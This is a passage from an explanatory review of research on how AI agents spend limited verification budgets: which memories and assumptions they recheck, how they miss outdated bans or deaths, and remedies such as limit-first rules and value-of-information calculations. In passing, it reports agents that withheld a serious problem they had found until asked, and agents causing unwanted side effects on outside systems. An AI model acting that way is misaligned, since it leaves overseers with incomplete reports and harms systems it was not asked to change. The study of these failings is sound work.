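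Prioritizing relevant facts worked well on average. With Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, the final choice was right 72.6% of the time, compared with 64.5% with random selection. But it did badly when every agent knew the misleading facts and only one agent knew each useful fact. In that situation, prioritizing the least repeated facts led to the right choice about 97% of the time with the two open models. Selecting by relevance lowered accuracy by 23 to 31 points across three models, even when the researchers supplied perfect relevance labels.

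The rarest-first rule did no better than random selection across all the scenarios. Accuracy depended on which option the remaining facts favoured and by how much. Qwen2.5-7B chose correctly 13.5% of the time when they favoured a wrong option by two, and 96.2% of the time when they favoured the right option by four or more.

An agent choosing checks by relevance can make a similar mistake. Suppose the migrating agent confirms that traffic will be low and that the licence price is unchanged. Both facts are relevant to the value of the migration, and together they raise it from 25 to 60. Checking the backup would still be worth 36, almost as much as before, because neither fact is evidence about whether the backup is complete.

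Repetition can make such a belief look safer than it is. In the study by Imel and colleagues, models gave extra weight to facts labeled as stated by several agents, although the researchers had given those facts to every agent. When the shared facts were the misleading ones, removing the labels from a complete list of facts raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points. If an agent's memory contains five notes that the backup finished, all copied from the same log entry, the agent has one piece of evidence and should be as willing to check it as it would be with one note.

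## Where agents spend a small checking budget

The tests in the previous section mostly concerned facts the agent didn't have. An agent with a long memory has a note on almost everything, but can check only a few notes against the records behind them. Nakayashiki had language models choose which notes to check when one was out of date, and most of the models usually left that one unchecked.

### Six memories and two checks

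In the main scenario, the agent runs growth experiments for a software company. It inherits six one-line memories from earlier agents and analysts, each with a link to an archived record. One is a warning not to use discounts again, because renewals fell by 12 points after discounts increased new accounts by 31%. The other five are about successes, such as a shorter onboarding process for new customers.

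Each run has two stages:

1. On day 76, a competitor is winning customers with low prices, and the company's own new customers are becoming less active. The agent chooses up to two memories whose records it wants to see, and names the action it intends to take.
2. On day 79, the competitor cuts its prices again, which makes a discount tempting. The agent reads the records it requested and makes its final choice from five actions. It can't request any more records.

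In half the runs, a newer record withdrew the ban on day 68. According to this record, the fall in renewals came from an error in the analysis, and discounts are now an approved response to price competition. If the agent requests the record behind the discount memory, it sees both versions, so one check is enough to discover the change. But nothing on day 76 shows the agent whether the ban has been withdrawn. A decision counts as correct if the agent chooses the discount when the ban has been withdrawn, or another action when the ban is still in force.

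### What the agents checked

Nakayashiki ran the scenario 1,800 times with six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents always used both checks, but they requested the discount record in only 20% of runs, and in 23% when Nakayashiki repeated the experiment with new wording. An agent choosing two memories at random would request it 33% of the time. When Nakayashiki replaced the ban and the fall in renewals with neutral details but kept the good news, the agents' rates rose to 67% and 73%.

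When the ban had lapsed, the agents still followed it in 116 of 150 runs. All 32 agents that requested the newer record decided correctly, compared with 2 of the 118 that did not.

Nakayashiki then reserved one of the two slots for the discount record, whatever the agent had asked for. Correct decisions rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. When the ban was still in force, the same change made almost no difference, because agents that followed the ban without checking were already right.

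A further experiment put an unrelated record in the reserved slot to test whether the agents were reacting to an unrequested record arriving first, whatever it contained. Correct decisions rose from 24 to only 35 of 150, compared with 145 for the discount record.

The result also holds in a second scenario, where the agent chooses a supplier and the outdated memory warns against a cheap one with a history of late deliveries. In the first version of this scenario, a sentence gave the agent three days to replace a supplier, but the new one needed six weeks to start, so the agent had a good reason to refuse even after reading the newer record. With that sentence corrected, reserving a slot raised correct decisions from 36 to 146 out of 150.

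Ten more models, most of them from other companies, made 247 correct decisions out of 250 in the discount scenario with the help, up from 92 without it. Some needed the help much more than others. Without it, when the ban had lapsed, xAI's Grok 4.6 missed the discount record in only 12% of runs, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b missed it every time. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick chose the discount in about half of the runs where it hadn't seen the record, whether or not the ban was in force, so many of its correct decisions were probably luck.

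### More checks, and dates on the records

Nakayashiki also varied the number of checks. The last column shows how much reserving a slot for the discount record improved decisions when the ban had lapsed.

| Checks allowed | Agents that requested the discount record | Random choice | Gain in correct decisions from a reserved slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% | not tested |
| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% | 76.7 points |
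| 3 | 41.7% | 50% | 54.0 points |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% | 10.7 points |

The agents therefore behaved as if the discount record were usually about fourth in priority, rather than avoiding it altogether. A developer whose agent can check four of six memories has little to fix, but an agent with hundreds of memories will rarely be able to check two thirds of them.

To show agents which records had changed, Nakayashiki added the date of the latest record to every memory. Three of the six memories had newer records, including the discount memory. Among runs in which the ban had lapsed, agents requested the discount record in 19.3% without the dates and 15.3% with them. The 95% interval for the difference runs from an 11-point fall to a 3-point rise, so the dates might have increased or decreased these requests. With the dates, agents checked a memory about simpler signup forms more often, in 77%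 of runs instead of 61%, but its newer record only confirmed what they already believed.

The general weakness of rechecking by age is that a date can show that a belief may be stale, but not whether the belief matters. This test of dates was weak, though, because the instructions still said that the archive would return "the original experiment record". An agent that took the instructions literally would have expected to see only the old version.

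### Putting limits first

A one-sentence instruction worked much better. It told the agent to prefer memories that state a limit or prohibition on an action it could take. Nakayashiki tested it with a new set of six memories, three of which stated limits. Only the ban on discounts could be out of date.

With two checks, the instruction raised requests for the discount record from 10% of runs to 99.7%. When the ban had lapsed, correct decisions rose from 16 of 150 to all 150, matching the result of reserving a slot. The instruction didn't identify the outdated memory, so a developer could use it without knowing in advance which memory was outdated. Another instruction of the same form, to prefer the oldest memories, had no effect when Nakayashiki tested it with one check.

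With only one check, the agents had to choose among the three limits, and the instruction was less effective. They requested the discount record in 43.7% of runs with the instruction and 0.3% without it. Choosing a limit at random would give 33%. With the instruction, the six models ranged from 12% to 96%, and two did worse than random.

The success with two checks also depended on which limit was outdated. In 296 of 300 runs, the agents checked the limits on discounts and on the onboarding process, but not the third, on referral rewards. They couldn't see which limit was outdated when they chose, so they would almost always have missed it if it had been the one on referral rewards. In this test, the outdated limit ruled out the most tempting action, so an agent that looked for relevant limits would also find the outdated one. Nakayashiki acknowledges that the rule's precision is unknown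 when the relevant limit and the outdated limit are different.

### Small changes in wording

A developer can't assume that every model will follow an instruction about what to check. *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (Nakayashiki, 2026) compared different ways of directing an agent's only check to the same record. One version gave just the record's label, while another described the record as one that could rule out an action the agent wasn't planning to take.

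Claude Opus 5 chose the intended record in all 40 runs with the description and in none of the 40 with the label. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed both. Across six models, the description did better than the label by 35 points. Across a separate group of nine, it did better by only 7 points, which didn't pass the test chosen in advance.

In a repeat of the test, adding the label to the description reduced Opus 5's score from 40 out of 40 to zero. The description still worked for Opus 5 when the researcher added a line confirming that the instruction was legitimate, or allowed two checks instead of one. The paper does not explain these effects.

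Better checking doesn't guarantee a better decision either. When the task continued to a final choice, the description made Opus 5 more likely to take the action that the current record supported, but made Fable 5.1, another Claude model, less likely to take it. Anyone who adopts the limit-first rule should therefore test it on the model they will use, and measure the model's decisions as well as its checks.

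### Whether the agents chose badly

The agents miss an outdated ban three times in four, but the experiment doesn't establish that they use their checks badly, because the value of checking a ban depends on how often bans lapse.

A ban resembles a strong belief that the backup is bad. When the migrating agent was 95% sure the backup was bad, a check was worth only 3.25, because the agent already planned to wait. So an agent can be right not to recheck a well-founded ban.

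In the main experiment, the ban had lapsed in half the runs, but the agents could not know that, and their instructions described the inherited memory as "generally reliable". Reserving a slot for the discount record raised correct decisions by 74 percentage points when the ban had lapsed. If only one ban in fifty lapses, the same change would add about 1.5 correct decisions per hundred.

The reserved slot behind those extra decisions takes away another check, which could lead to errors. The main experiment couldn't measure this effect because no other memory ever went out of date. If the onboarding memory had sometimes been wrong too, skipping that check would have caused some errors.

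Timing also partly excuses the agents. When the memory contained a discount ban that had since lapsed, none of them intended to offer a discount on day 76. Discounting became tempting on day 79, after they had used their checks. But the competitor's low prices were already in the first message, so an agent thinking ahead could have foreseen that it might soon want to know whether discounts were allowed.

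It makes sense that agents checked the discount memory more often when it omitted the ban. In half of those runs, the archived record still contained the ban, so a check could stop the agent from doing something the company had forbidden. Agents that chose their own checks took the forbidden action in 32 of 150 runs.

Nakayashiki concludes only that agents are vulnerable if a ban lapses, not that their choices are irrational in expectation. Testing the stronger claim would require measuring how often real bans lapse and how much an agent loses by obeying them too long.

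### The link to confirmation-seeking

According to Nakayashiki, an earlier study with the same scenario found that agents concentrated their checks on memories supporting the plan they already held. This resembles a habit psychologists have studied in people since Peter Wason's experiments in 1960. In Wason's best-known task, people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to find the rule behind them by proposing other sets of three. Someone who suspects "even numbers rising by two" might try 8, 10, 12. If the real rule is "any rising numbers", every set that fits the guess also fits the real rule, so tests of this kind can't show that the guess is wrong.

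Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that much of what psychologists call confirmation bias is better understood as a "positive test strategy", in which people test cases where their hypothesis predicts a yes. Such a test can still prove them wrong. For example, someone who guesses that a rule is "numbers increasing by two" might test 8, 10, 12. If the rule were "even numbers below ten", the test would fail and expose the mistake.

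Language models can have a similar problem with confirmation bias. In a rule-discovery task in *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), an instruction meant to reduce this bias raised the models' average success rate from 42% to 56%.

An agent that checks the records behind its own plan is doing something like a positive test. It might discover that the plan rests on a mistake, so it isn't necessarily looking for reassurance. It also follows the rule of checking an action's premises. But an agent that checks only what supports its chosen action can miss a mistake about the actions it has ruled out. For example, it may have chosen "improve onboarding" over a discount because it believes discounts are banned, but that belief isn't obviously a premise of "improve onboarding".

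There is good evidence that the agent's plan affects what it checks. In one experiment in *Plan Pointers*, Nakayashiki described two plans to the agent and changed only the character that showed which one was active. This changed how often the agent checked the discount memory by 78 points, and by 82 in a repeat.

Agents may also have missed checks because a memory that includes its own warning can look as though someone has already examined and settled the matter. This can't fully explain the missed checks, because when three memories stated limits, agents with two checks and no special instruction asked to check at least one of the other two limits in 89% of runs. The agents may also have judged, perhaps correctly, that the ban was unlikely to have changed. The experiments on outdated bans didn't separate these explanations, so they don't show that confirmation-seeking caused the missed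 checks.

### Knowing how much budget is left

The agents in these experiments knew exactly how many checks they had. In ordinary work, an agent also has to judge how much of its budget the rest of the task will use, and models are poor at this. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded agents solving puzzles, answering search questions, fixing software and managing a warehouse. It then replayed each run one step at a time. At each step, the same model had to either estimate, as a range, how much more of the budget the run would use or declare the task impossible.

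On all four kinds of task, all five models underestimated how much more budget they would need more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Task performance correlated only weakly (about 0.35) with accuracy in judging whether the task could still be finished.

The estimates were still useful for deciding when to give up. Stopping a run as soon as the model classified the task as impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the text processed in failed runs, while lowering the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Training also raised a small model's accuracy in predicting whether a task was feasible from 25.5% to about 90% on one puzzle. Estimating the resources a task would need was harder for the model, and after further training its ranges contained the true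 figure only 47% of the time.

Agents can also leave much of their budget unused. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) allowed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 100 searches per question on a hard web-research test. It used 14 on average and answered 12.6% correctly. When they limited it to 10 searches but showed it the number remaining after each step, it used 8.5 on average and answered 12.8% correctly. Models have improved a lot since then, but a counter is easy to add and might help an agent that doesn't keep track of its checks.

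Both studies concern how much an agent spends on checking, and neither tested whether agents choose the right beliefs to check. An agent could spend the right amount and still fail to recheck the outdated ban.

### Rationing in a game and at work

Wang and Xu (2026), in *AllocBench*, found that models can ration a budget in a simple game but fail to do so in practical work. In the game, 60 balls in eight colours arrive one at a time. The agent can choose to keep only three balls, but after each choice it also collects every later ball of that colour. Three colours are common and five are rare, so a patient agent waits for a colour to appear again before using a choice on it.

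The researchers then tested the same sequence of choices in a practical setting, replacing the balls with maths problems of eight types. Instead of keeping a colour, the agent claimed a type of problem or wrote a reusable program to solve it. The table shows how often each model used one of its three choices on the first example of a type.

| Model | Coloured balls | Claims a problem type, no code | Must write code, which nobody tests | Writes and runs a program |
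|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |

In the ball game, Opus 4.8 wrote that it was still gathering information and should wait. When writing programs, it started on the first problem and mentioned its budget only when the budget was nearly gone. The two GPT models ran without extended reasoning and might have done better with it.

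Like the agents that ignored the ban, these models were not necessarily wrong to act early. An agent that considered every mix of common and rare types equally plausible would expect to score almost the same by choosing at first sight (36.7) as by waiting for a repeat (37.0). On the sequences that Wang and Xu used, which always included a rare type among the first three items, choosing at first sight scored 34.6 and waiting scored 43.0. The stronger evidence is that the models behaved differently in different settings, even though the sequences and the limit of three stayed the same.

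Training on the game didn't solve this. A small Qwen model learned to wait, and the share of choices it made at first sight fell from 74% to 6%. It still waited when the balls became coins or arrows, but went back to choosing early when the items were maths problems, even when it didn't have to write any code.

The test is about building tools, so it is only indirect evidence about checking beliefs. But it gives a reason to doubt that an agent will ration its checks during a migration just because it can explain how. Wang and Xu suggest having one agent decide when to build a tool and another build it. A developer could try the same division with checks, so that the agent choosing them isn't also doing the migration.

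### When the same score means different things

A developer can have a separate program, rather than the agent, choose what to check, using a score for the model's uncertainty. In *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification*, Yang (2026) tested this on answers to coding and maths problems. ("Heteroskedastic" means that the amount of noise varies between groups.) The program calculated each answer's uncertainty from the probabilities the model had given to its words, divided that by the estimated cost of a check, and checked the answers with the highest results.

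This works best if a given score means the same thing for every answer, but Yang found that it didn't. Among the most expensive quarter of the coding answers from the model Qwen3-8B, 71% were wrong, but the score had no statistically significant relation to which ones were wrong. In the next most expensive quarter, the score did help distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

Yang therefore sorted the answers into four groups by estimated cost and set a separate cutoff for each. The table gives the share of checked answers that were wrong when the program's budget was 20% of the cost of checking every answer. A higher share means fewer checks went to correct answers.

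| Model and task | Random checks | One cutoff | Separate cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, coding | 64% | 69% | 84% |
| Qwen3-8B, coding | 55% | 61% | 66% |
| GPT-4o-mini, coding | 53% | 55% | 61% |
| LLaMA3-8B, maths | 61% | 77% | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 25% | 38% | 31% |

Separate cutoffs helped with coding but made results worse on Qwen3-8B's maths answers. Yang therefore tried both methods on a sample of answers first, and used separate cutoffs only if the sample supported them. This kept most of the gains on coding and avoided the loss on maths.

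An agent that ranks its memories by confidence could recheck the wrong ones, because its 70% confidence in a price it learned in training and its 70% confidence in a recent log entry may not be equally reliable. Comparing its past confidence with the results of past checks, separately for each source, would show whether one confidence cutoff works for all of them.

Yang counts every wrong answer the same. Even a score that worked equally well for every group would therefore ignore how much each error matters, as uncertainty rules usually do, and the migrating agent would check the licence price first.

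## Assumptions agents do not notice

All four rules rank beliefs that the agent has already listed. If the migrating agent never thinks of the backup, its list contains only traffic, the licence price and the exchange rate. Going ahead appears to be worth 100 − 15 − 20 = 65. Even with heavy traffic and a changed price, it appears to be worth 10, so the agent concludes that no check could change its decision. It migrates without checking anything and gives up the 37.4 it could have gained by testing the backup. Checking every premise on the list wouldn't help, because the backup isn't on it.

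Unnoticed assumptions cause many failures in practice. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents using 2025 models to find the error that decided each outcome. The most common cause, at 30.7%, was acting on an unverified assumption about the task or the agent's surroundings. In one run, a command to enter a project's folder failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked. The agent then built a whole website in the wrong folder and got its first error message at step 23. Printing the current folder's name would have revealed the problem at step 3.

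In the failed runs, the decisive error came at a median of step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16. An agent that questions its assumptions only after seeing an error message will therefore often be too late.

### Changes the request doesn't mention

When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was asked whether the Bayeux Tapestry Museum would be open, it searched the web and found that the museum was closed until October 2027. But it recommended the museum as an afternoon stop, without checking, when asked for a five-day itinerary in Normandy. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) builds a test from pairs of requests like these. Changes such as the museum's closure are easy to find online, unlike the hidden facts in Ask2Decide, which only an operator knew.

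The test covers deaths of public figures and officials leaving office between February and June 2026. One case is the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died on 5 March. In the direct request, the agent must say whether Hoare is alive. In the indirect one, it must suggest veteran British computer scientists, known for criticizing early programming languages, who could write a new foreword for a book. An agent that suggests Hoare has not taken his death into account.

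But an agent might leave Hoare out by chance, without learning of the death. Phukan and colleagues dealt with this as follows:

1. They used only events later than any training cutoff the models' developers had reported.
2. They gave each agent the indirect request three times with search switched off. These answers stood in for what the agent would have recommended before the event.
3. They kept the request for that agent only if it recommended the person all three times.
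4. They switched search on and counted an answer as correct if it no longer recommended the person.

Without search, every agent would therefore score zero on its own set of indirect requests. This makes it unlikely that an agent left out the dead person by chance. But a search could still lead an agent to other candidates without revealing the death, so the scores may slightly overstate how often agents noticed it.

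Phukan and colleagues tested eight models at low and high reasoning effort, which sets how much a model reasons before answering. All eight used a shared search tool, and six also used their developer's own. The table shows the median drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from direct to indirect requests.

| Search tool and effort | Deaths | Ended terms of office |
|---|---|---|
| Own tool, low effort | 40.5 | 18.7 |
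| Own tool, high effort | 27.5 | 15.0 |
| Shared tool, low effort | 42.5 | 13.0 |
| Shared tool, high effort | 21.8 | 8.2 |

The models differed widely. When they used their own tools at high effort, GPT-5.4 dropped only from 100% to 92% accuracy on deaths, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro dropped from 86% to 34.5%.

The shared tool logged every search, so the researchers could see where the agents went wrong. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and effort, at least 75% of the failures on deaths occurred because the agent made no search or searched only for things that couldn't have revealed the death. Claude Opus 4.7 made no search for 68% of the indirect requests about deaths at low effort and 23% at high effort. When it searched at least twice, it was right almost 80% of the time, close to the other models, so its main weakness was failing to decide to search.

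Higher effort helped mostly by making agents check more often. On deaths, it reduced failures caused by never checking by an average of 28.9 points and raised accuracy by 28.1 points.

Under the shared tool's instructions, the models already had to search if a fact might have changed since training. An agent can follow that instruction only if it notices that its answer depends on the fact. An agent that recommends inviting Hoare assumes he is alive without writing it, so nothing in the text prompts the agent to check.

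In a smaller number of failures, the agent had checked first. DeepSeek V4 Pro searched for "Ed Iskenderian alive 2025" and found articles celebrating the engine builder's 104th birthday, although he had died in February 2026. GLM-5.1 retrieved a report that the American football player Craig Morton had died and still recommended him.

The results show that agents often fail to look for a change they could easily find. They don't show how often ordinary recommendations are out of date, because the test included only people who had died or left office and whom the agents had consistently recommended from memory.

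### Why agents can't simply check everything

The agents were better at noticing that officials had left office than that people had died. Phukan and colleagues suggest that the models are more likely to check who holds an office because officeholders change routinely. A death is rarer, but it rules out every invitation to that person. The researchers therefore recommend considering both how likely an assumption is to be out of date and how much the answer depends on it.

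This is close to the expected value rule, under which an agent rechecks the backup before the licence price, even though the price is more likely to have changed.

Another remedy would be to tell the agent to verify every fact its answer relies on. Phukan and colleagues expect this to help but didn't test it, and they warn that exhaustive checking scales poorly. The agent has to think of every assumption behind every candidate, then find and check a replacement for each candidate that fails.

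Replacing candidates who fail a check adds little work when most facts still hold. Suppose an agent must recommend five people, and each recommendation depends on three independent facts. If every fact is true, the agent makes 15 checks. If each fact has a 10% chance of being false, and the agent drops a candidate at the first failed check, it needs about 19 checks on average. If that chance is 50%, it needs 70. The harder problem is thinking of the three facts to check.

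Even an agent that verifies all its assumptions can miss a better option. In an example from Phukan and colleagues, someone asks where to go on safari next month. A popular reserve is still open, but a drought has driven the animals away. An agent that checks whether the reserve is open will recommend it, without considering other places that now offer better sightings. Thinking of everything that could spoil a safari is much harder than predicting poor sightings from a known drought.

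### Changes already in the conversation

An agent can also miss a change when the evidence is already in its memory. *STALE*, the test by Chao and colleagues that includes the cyclist with a broken leg, has 400 such scenarios. Each hides an old remark and a newer one that undermines it in a long conversation history, and the agent then answers three separate questions:

- **Detecting the change:** does the user still commute by bicycle?
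- **Rejecting a false premise:** since the user rides every day, what maintenance does the bicycle need?
- **Acting on the new state:** can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

The table gives selected results, averaged over changes to the same fact and changes that follow from a different one. CUPMem is a memory system that Chao and colleagues built around the older model GPT-4o-mini.

| System | Detects the change | Rejects the premise | Acts on the new state | Overall |
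|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.0% | 1.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Five other models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Llama 3.3, MiniMax-M2.5 and a smaller Qwen3.5) scored between 2.6% and 14.6% overall. The study included no Claude models, and the newest models it tested date from early 2026.

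Gemini 3.1 Pro usually identified a change when asked about it, but it accepted the outdated premise in 78% of questions that contained one. A user who no longer rides daily but says "since I ride every day" can therefore lead an agent to overlook a change it would identify if asked.

Agents can also fail after finding the new evidence. LightMem, an existing memory system, retrieved the newer remark for 67.8% of the questions that required acting on it, but 78.6% of those answers were still wrong. CUPMem instead looks for affected beliefs as soon as new information arrives. If the user moves house, for example, it rechecks what it has stored about their commute. This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, but CUPMem still acted on the new state less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

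Some of the expected inferences are debatable. In one of the paper's examples, a user who lived in Portland mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat, and the assistant is expected to conclude that the user has moved. The user might only be travelling, so an assistant could reasonably be unsure.

### Listing assumptions before acting

An obvious remedy is to have the agent list its assumptions and check the important ones before acting. No controlled experiment appears to have tested this whole procedure on agents working with live systems. Such an experiment would give the same agent the same number of checks with and without the list, and compare the results of its actions. Existing studies have tested parts of the procedure or similar procedures, with mixed results.

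Language models often leave important assumptions unstated. In *AssumptionMiner*, Wu (2026) collected 180 programs that language models had written from incomplete instructions and found an average of 3.8 unstated assumptions in each. For example, a model asked to write a program that finds two numbers that add up to a target might assume that the program should return their positions in the list instead of the numbers themselves. The best arrangement of open models scored 0.66 at identifying these assumptions, on a scale where 1 means listing all of them and nothing else.

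Newer models mention assumptions unprompted more often, but still not reliably. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) had models write programs to predict people's risk if they went untreated, using data only from untreated people. This works only if certain assumptions hold, such as that no unrecorded factor affected both who received treatment and how they fared. The first group of models named at least one key assumption in 2.4% of the relevant responses, and a newer group in 21.1%. On child-welfare problems, Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 29 of 30 responses.

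*When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) provides the closest controlled evidence. In its experiments, models listed the premises of a draft answer and compared them with the user's history. GPT-5.5 found the outdated premise 88% of the time when the question asked about it directly, 100% when the question presupposed it, and 38% when the request was open-ended. Showing the model worked examples or asking it to reason step by step lowered the open-ended rate to 13%. A list of weekend activities in Seattle doesn't state that the user lives there, so a model looking for claims in the draft can easily miss the assumption.

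Sun and He's program therefore also lists what has changed in the user's life and checks whether the draft fits each change. In development tests on 400 open-ended requests, this corrected 135 answers and spoiled 9, while listing the draft's premises alone did about as well as no audit. On the full *STALE* test, with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the answers, the score rose from 39.5% without an audit to 68.6% with both audits. A further step that identified and verified each change raised it to 73.6%, compared with 69.2% for a control with the same evidence and number of model calls.

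When nothing had changed, the most accurate version of this method still rewrote 80% of answers, mostly by adding questions for the user. A more restrained version rewrote 3% and scored 72.3%. On a harder set of 120 scenarios, the method didn't improve accuracy. It also needs a record of the change, so it couldn't have alerted an agent to Tony Hoare's death unless the agent had already come across the news.

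Writing down a plan is simpler, but it may not expose a mistake. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, told coding agents to state their understanding of a bug and their strategy for fixing it before changing any code. Success rates hardly changed, from 65.2% to 64.8% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 44.4% to 46.0% for GPT-5. Models often produced similar wrong fixes in repeated attempts, so they may have written down the same misunderstanding each time.

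*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested an instruction for agents to list every change they intended to make to outside systems before making any. The share of tasks with unwanted side effects fell from 24.3% to 13.0% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. It fell by 5.2 percentage points for both GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, drops too small to rule out chance. The agents were asked to list actions, and such a list can leave out the beliefs behind them.

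One small positive result supports organizing and scoring assumptions. *From Assumptions to Actions* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for simulated household robots. The planner extracts assumptions from a model's reasoning, such as where an object might be, and arranges them in a tree of possible situations. It then scores each action by how likely its situation is, how much the action would help and how much effort it would take. With GPT-4o mini, the robots finished in an average of 42.8 steps, compared with 46.8 without the tree and 47.3 without the scores. The comparison used only ten household tasks, too few to establish how large the benefit is.

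Asking a second agent to look for assumptions the first one missed may not help much. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents working through long chains of requests, found that agents asked to review work "barely tell right from wrong". People may do better at finding these assumptions if they ask an agent to explain the work to them. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a project that used agents to verify an operating system. Starting a new agent and asking it to explain the project's problems and its plan often helped the team uncover assumptions the work depended on. Sometimes an agent had already identified a serious problem but didn't mention it until someone asked. The team had no comparison group, so it couldn't measure how much the explanations helped.

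A thorough list of assumptions can also be too long to check. In *I applied Audit standards to LLM agents. It reliably exposes hidden assumptions*, an accountant describes having an agent break a task into more than 120 small actions and mark whether it could verify what each one needed. About 70% of the actions failed this test. An agent that can make only a few checks would still need a rule for choosing which assumptions to check.

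## Explicit calculation and training as remedies

The models in Ask2Decide did only slightly better than chance when they chose their own questions. An instruction to check limits first can help, but it doesn't specify how much each check is worth. A developer can also make the model calculate that value, give it better probabilities, or train it to ask when something is missing. The main tests of these remedies mostly involve asking a user questions.

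### Calculating the value of a question

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information: A Framework for Human-Agent Communication*, had language models apply the expected value rule before every question. In their guessing games, it works as follows:

1. The model writes five yes-or-no questions.
2. It gives a probability for each possible answer to the game, such as each animal on a list.
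3. For each question, it predicts the reply it would get if each possibility were true.
4. It adds each likely reply to the conversation and estimates the probabilities again.
5. The program uses these estimates to calculate the value of each question, then subtracts its cost. It asks the question with the highest result, or guesses if no result is above zero.

The model had to pick one of 100 animals for a payoff of 1, or diagnose one of 15 diseases for a payoff of 10. The researchers set these payoffs and the cost of each question, and the model estimated the probabilities.

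Dong and colleagues give an example from an animal guessing game in which each question costs 0.05. After eight questions, the agent is 55% confident that the animal is an alpaca. It estimates that the best next question is worth 0.05, no more than it costs, so it stops and guesses correctly. An agent with a 90% confidence threshold makes the same guess after 17 questions. The nine extra questions cost 0.45, almost half the prize.

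In the diagnosis, confidence reaches 90% after nine questions. The agent with the threshold stops there and wrongly diagnoses irritable bowel syndrome. The calculating agent values another question at 0.70, fourteen times the penalty for asking it, so it continues. After question 13 the value has fallen to 0.04, which is below the penalty, so the agent stops and diagnoses constipation.

When the agent should stop asking questions depends on the stakes, as it did for the assistant that repays a friend. If the agent's best guess has a probability *q* of being right and a right guess is worth *U*, a perfect answer can add at most *U* × (1 − *q*). If each question subtracts 0.05, no question is worth asking above 95% confidence in the animal game or above 99.5% in the diagnosis. Below those levels, whether to ask depends on whether any available question would help, which a confidence threshold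 doesn't measure.

### Calculation compared with confidence thresholds

The next table shows how OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did when each question cost 0.05. The net payoff is the share of correct guesses times the prize, minus the cost of the questions.

| Method | Animals: correct | Questions | Net payoff | Diagnoses: correct | Questions | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates the value of each question | 74% | 11.5 | 0.17 | 78% | 8.0 | 7.40 |
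| Asks until 90% confident | 59% | 8.5 | 0.17 | 65% | 6.5 | 6.18 |
| Asks until 70% confident | 45% | 5.7 | 0.17 | 60% | 4.6 | 5.77 |
| Always asks ten questions | 60% | 10 | 0.10 | 78% | 10 | 7.30 |
| Decides for itself when to stop | 68% | 17.8 | −0.21 | 53% | 6.3 | 4.99 |

In the animal game, the extra correct guesses only offset the extra questions, so calculation did no better than a threshold. In the diagnoses, it gained 1.2 over the best threshold but only 0.1 over always asking ten questions. The highest threshold in these results was 90%, and a higher one might have done better on the diagnoses. The calculating agent also picked the best of five questions, while the others wrote one at a time, so some of its advantage may come from better questions rather than better decisions about when to stop.

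The largest advantage the paper reports for calculation over tuned alternatives is 1.36, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on a combined score for both games. In that comparison, which covered different question costs, calculation scored 5.01 and the best alternative 3.65. But a fuller set of results in the same paper, for the same model and cost, lists scores of 4.05 and 3.79, a difference of only 0.26.

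Calculation did worse than the alternatives when the penalty per question was higher. At a penalty of 0.10, it scored 1.38 and a tuned threshold scored 2.28. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. With accurate probabilities, calculation should do at least as well on average as asking nothing, because the agent can always decline to ask. The model's estimates of how much its questions would help were therefore probably too high.

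Calculation also made little difference in the test most like ordinary agent work, in which GPT-4.1 shopped online from requests that left out details. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, calculation and the 90% threshold both scored 0.60. With a penalty of 0.05, calculation scored 0.52 and buying without asking scored 0.54.

### When the model also estimates the payoffs

An agent at work seldom has a list of 15 possible answers and a fixed prize. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, describe a method called REVOIR in which the model supplies more of this itself. Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which could mean the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. The agent then does the following:

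1. It lists up to five things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. The program turns the scores into probabilities.
2. It drafts an answer and scores how well that answer would serve each meaning. The average, weighted by probability, is the value of answering now.
3. It writes five questions and predicts the user's reply to each under every meaning. After each predicted reply, it updates the probabilities and drafts and scores a new answer.
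4. It asks the best question if the expected score, minus the cost of the exchange, is higher than the value of answering now.

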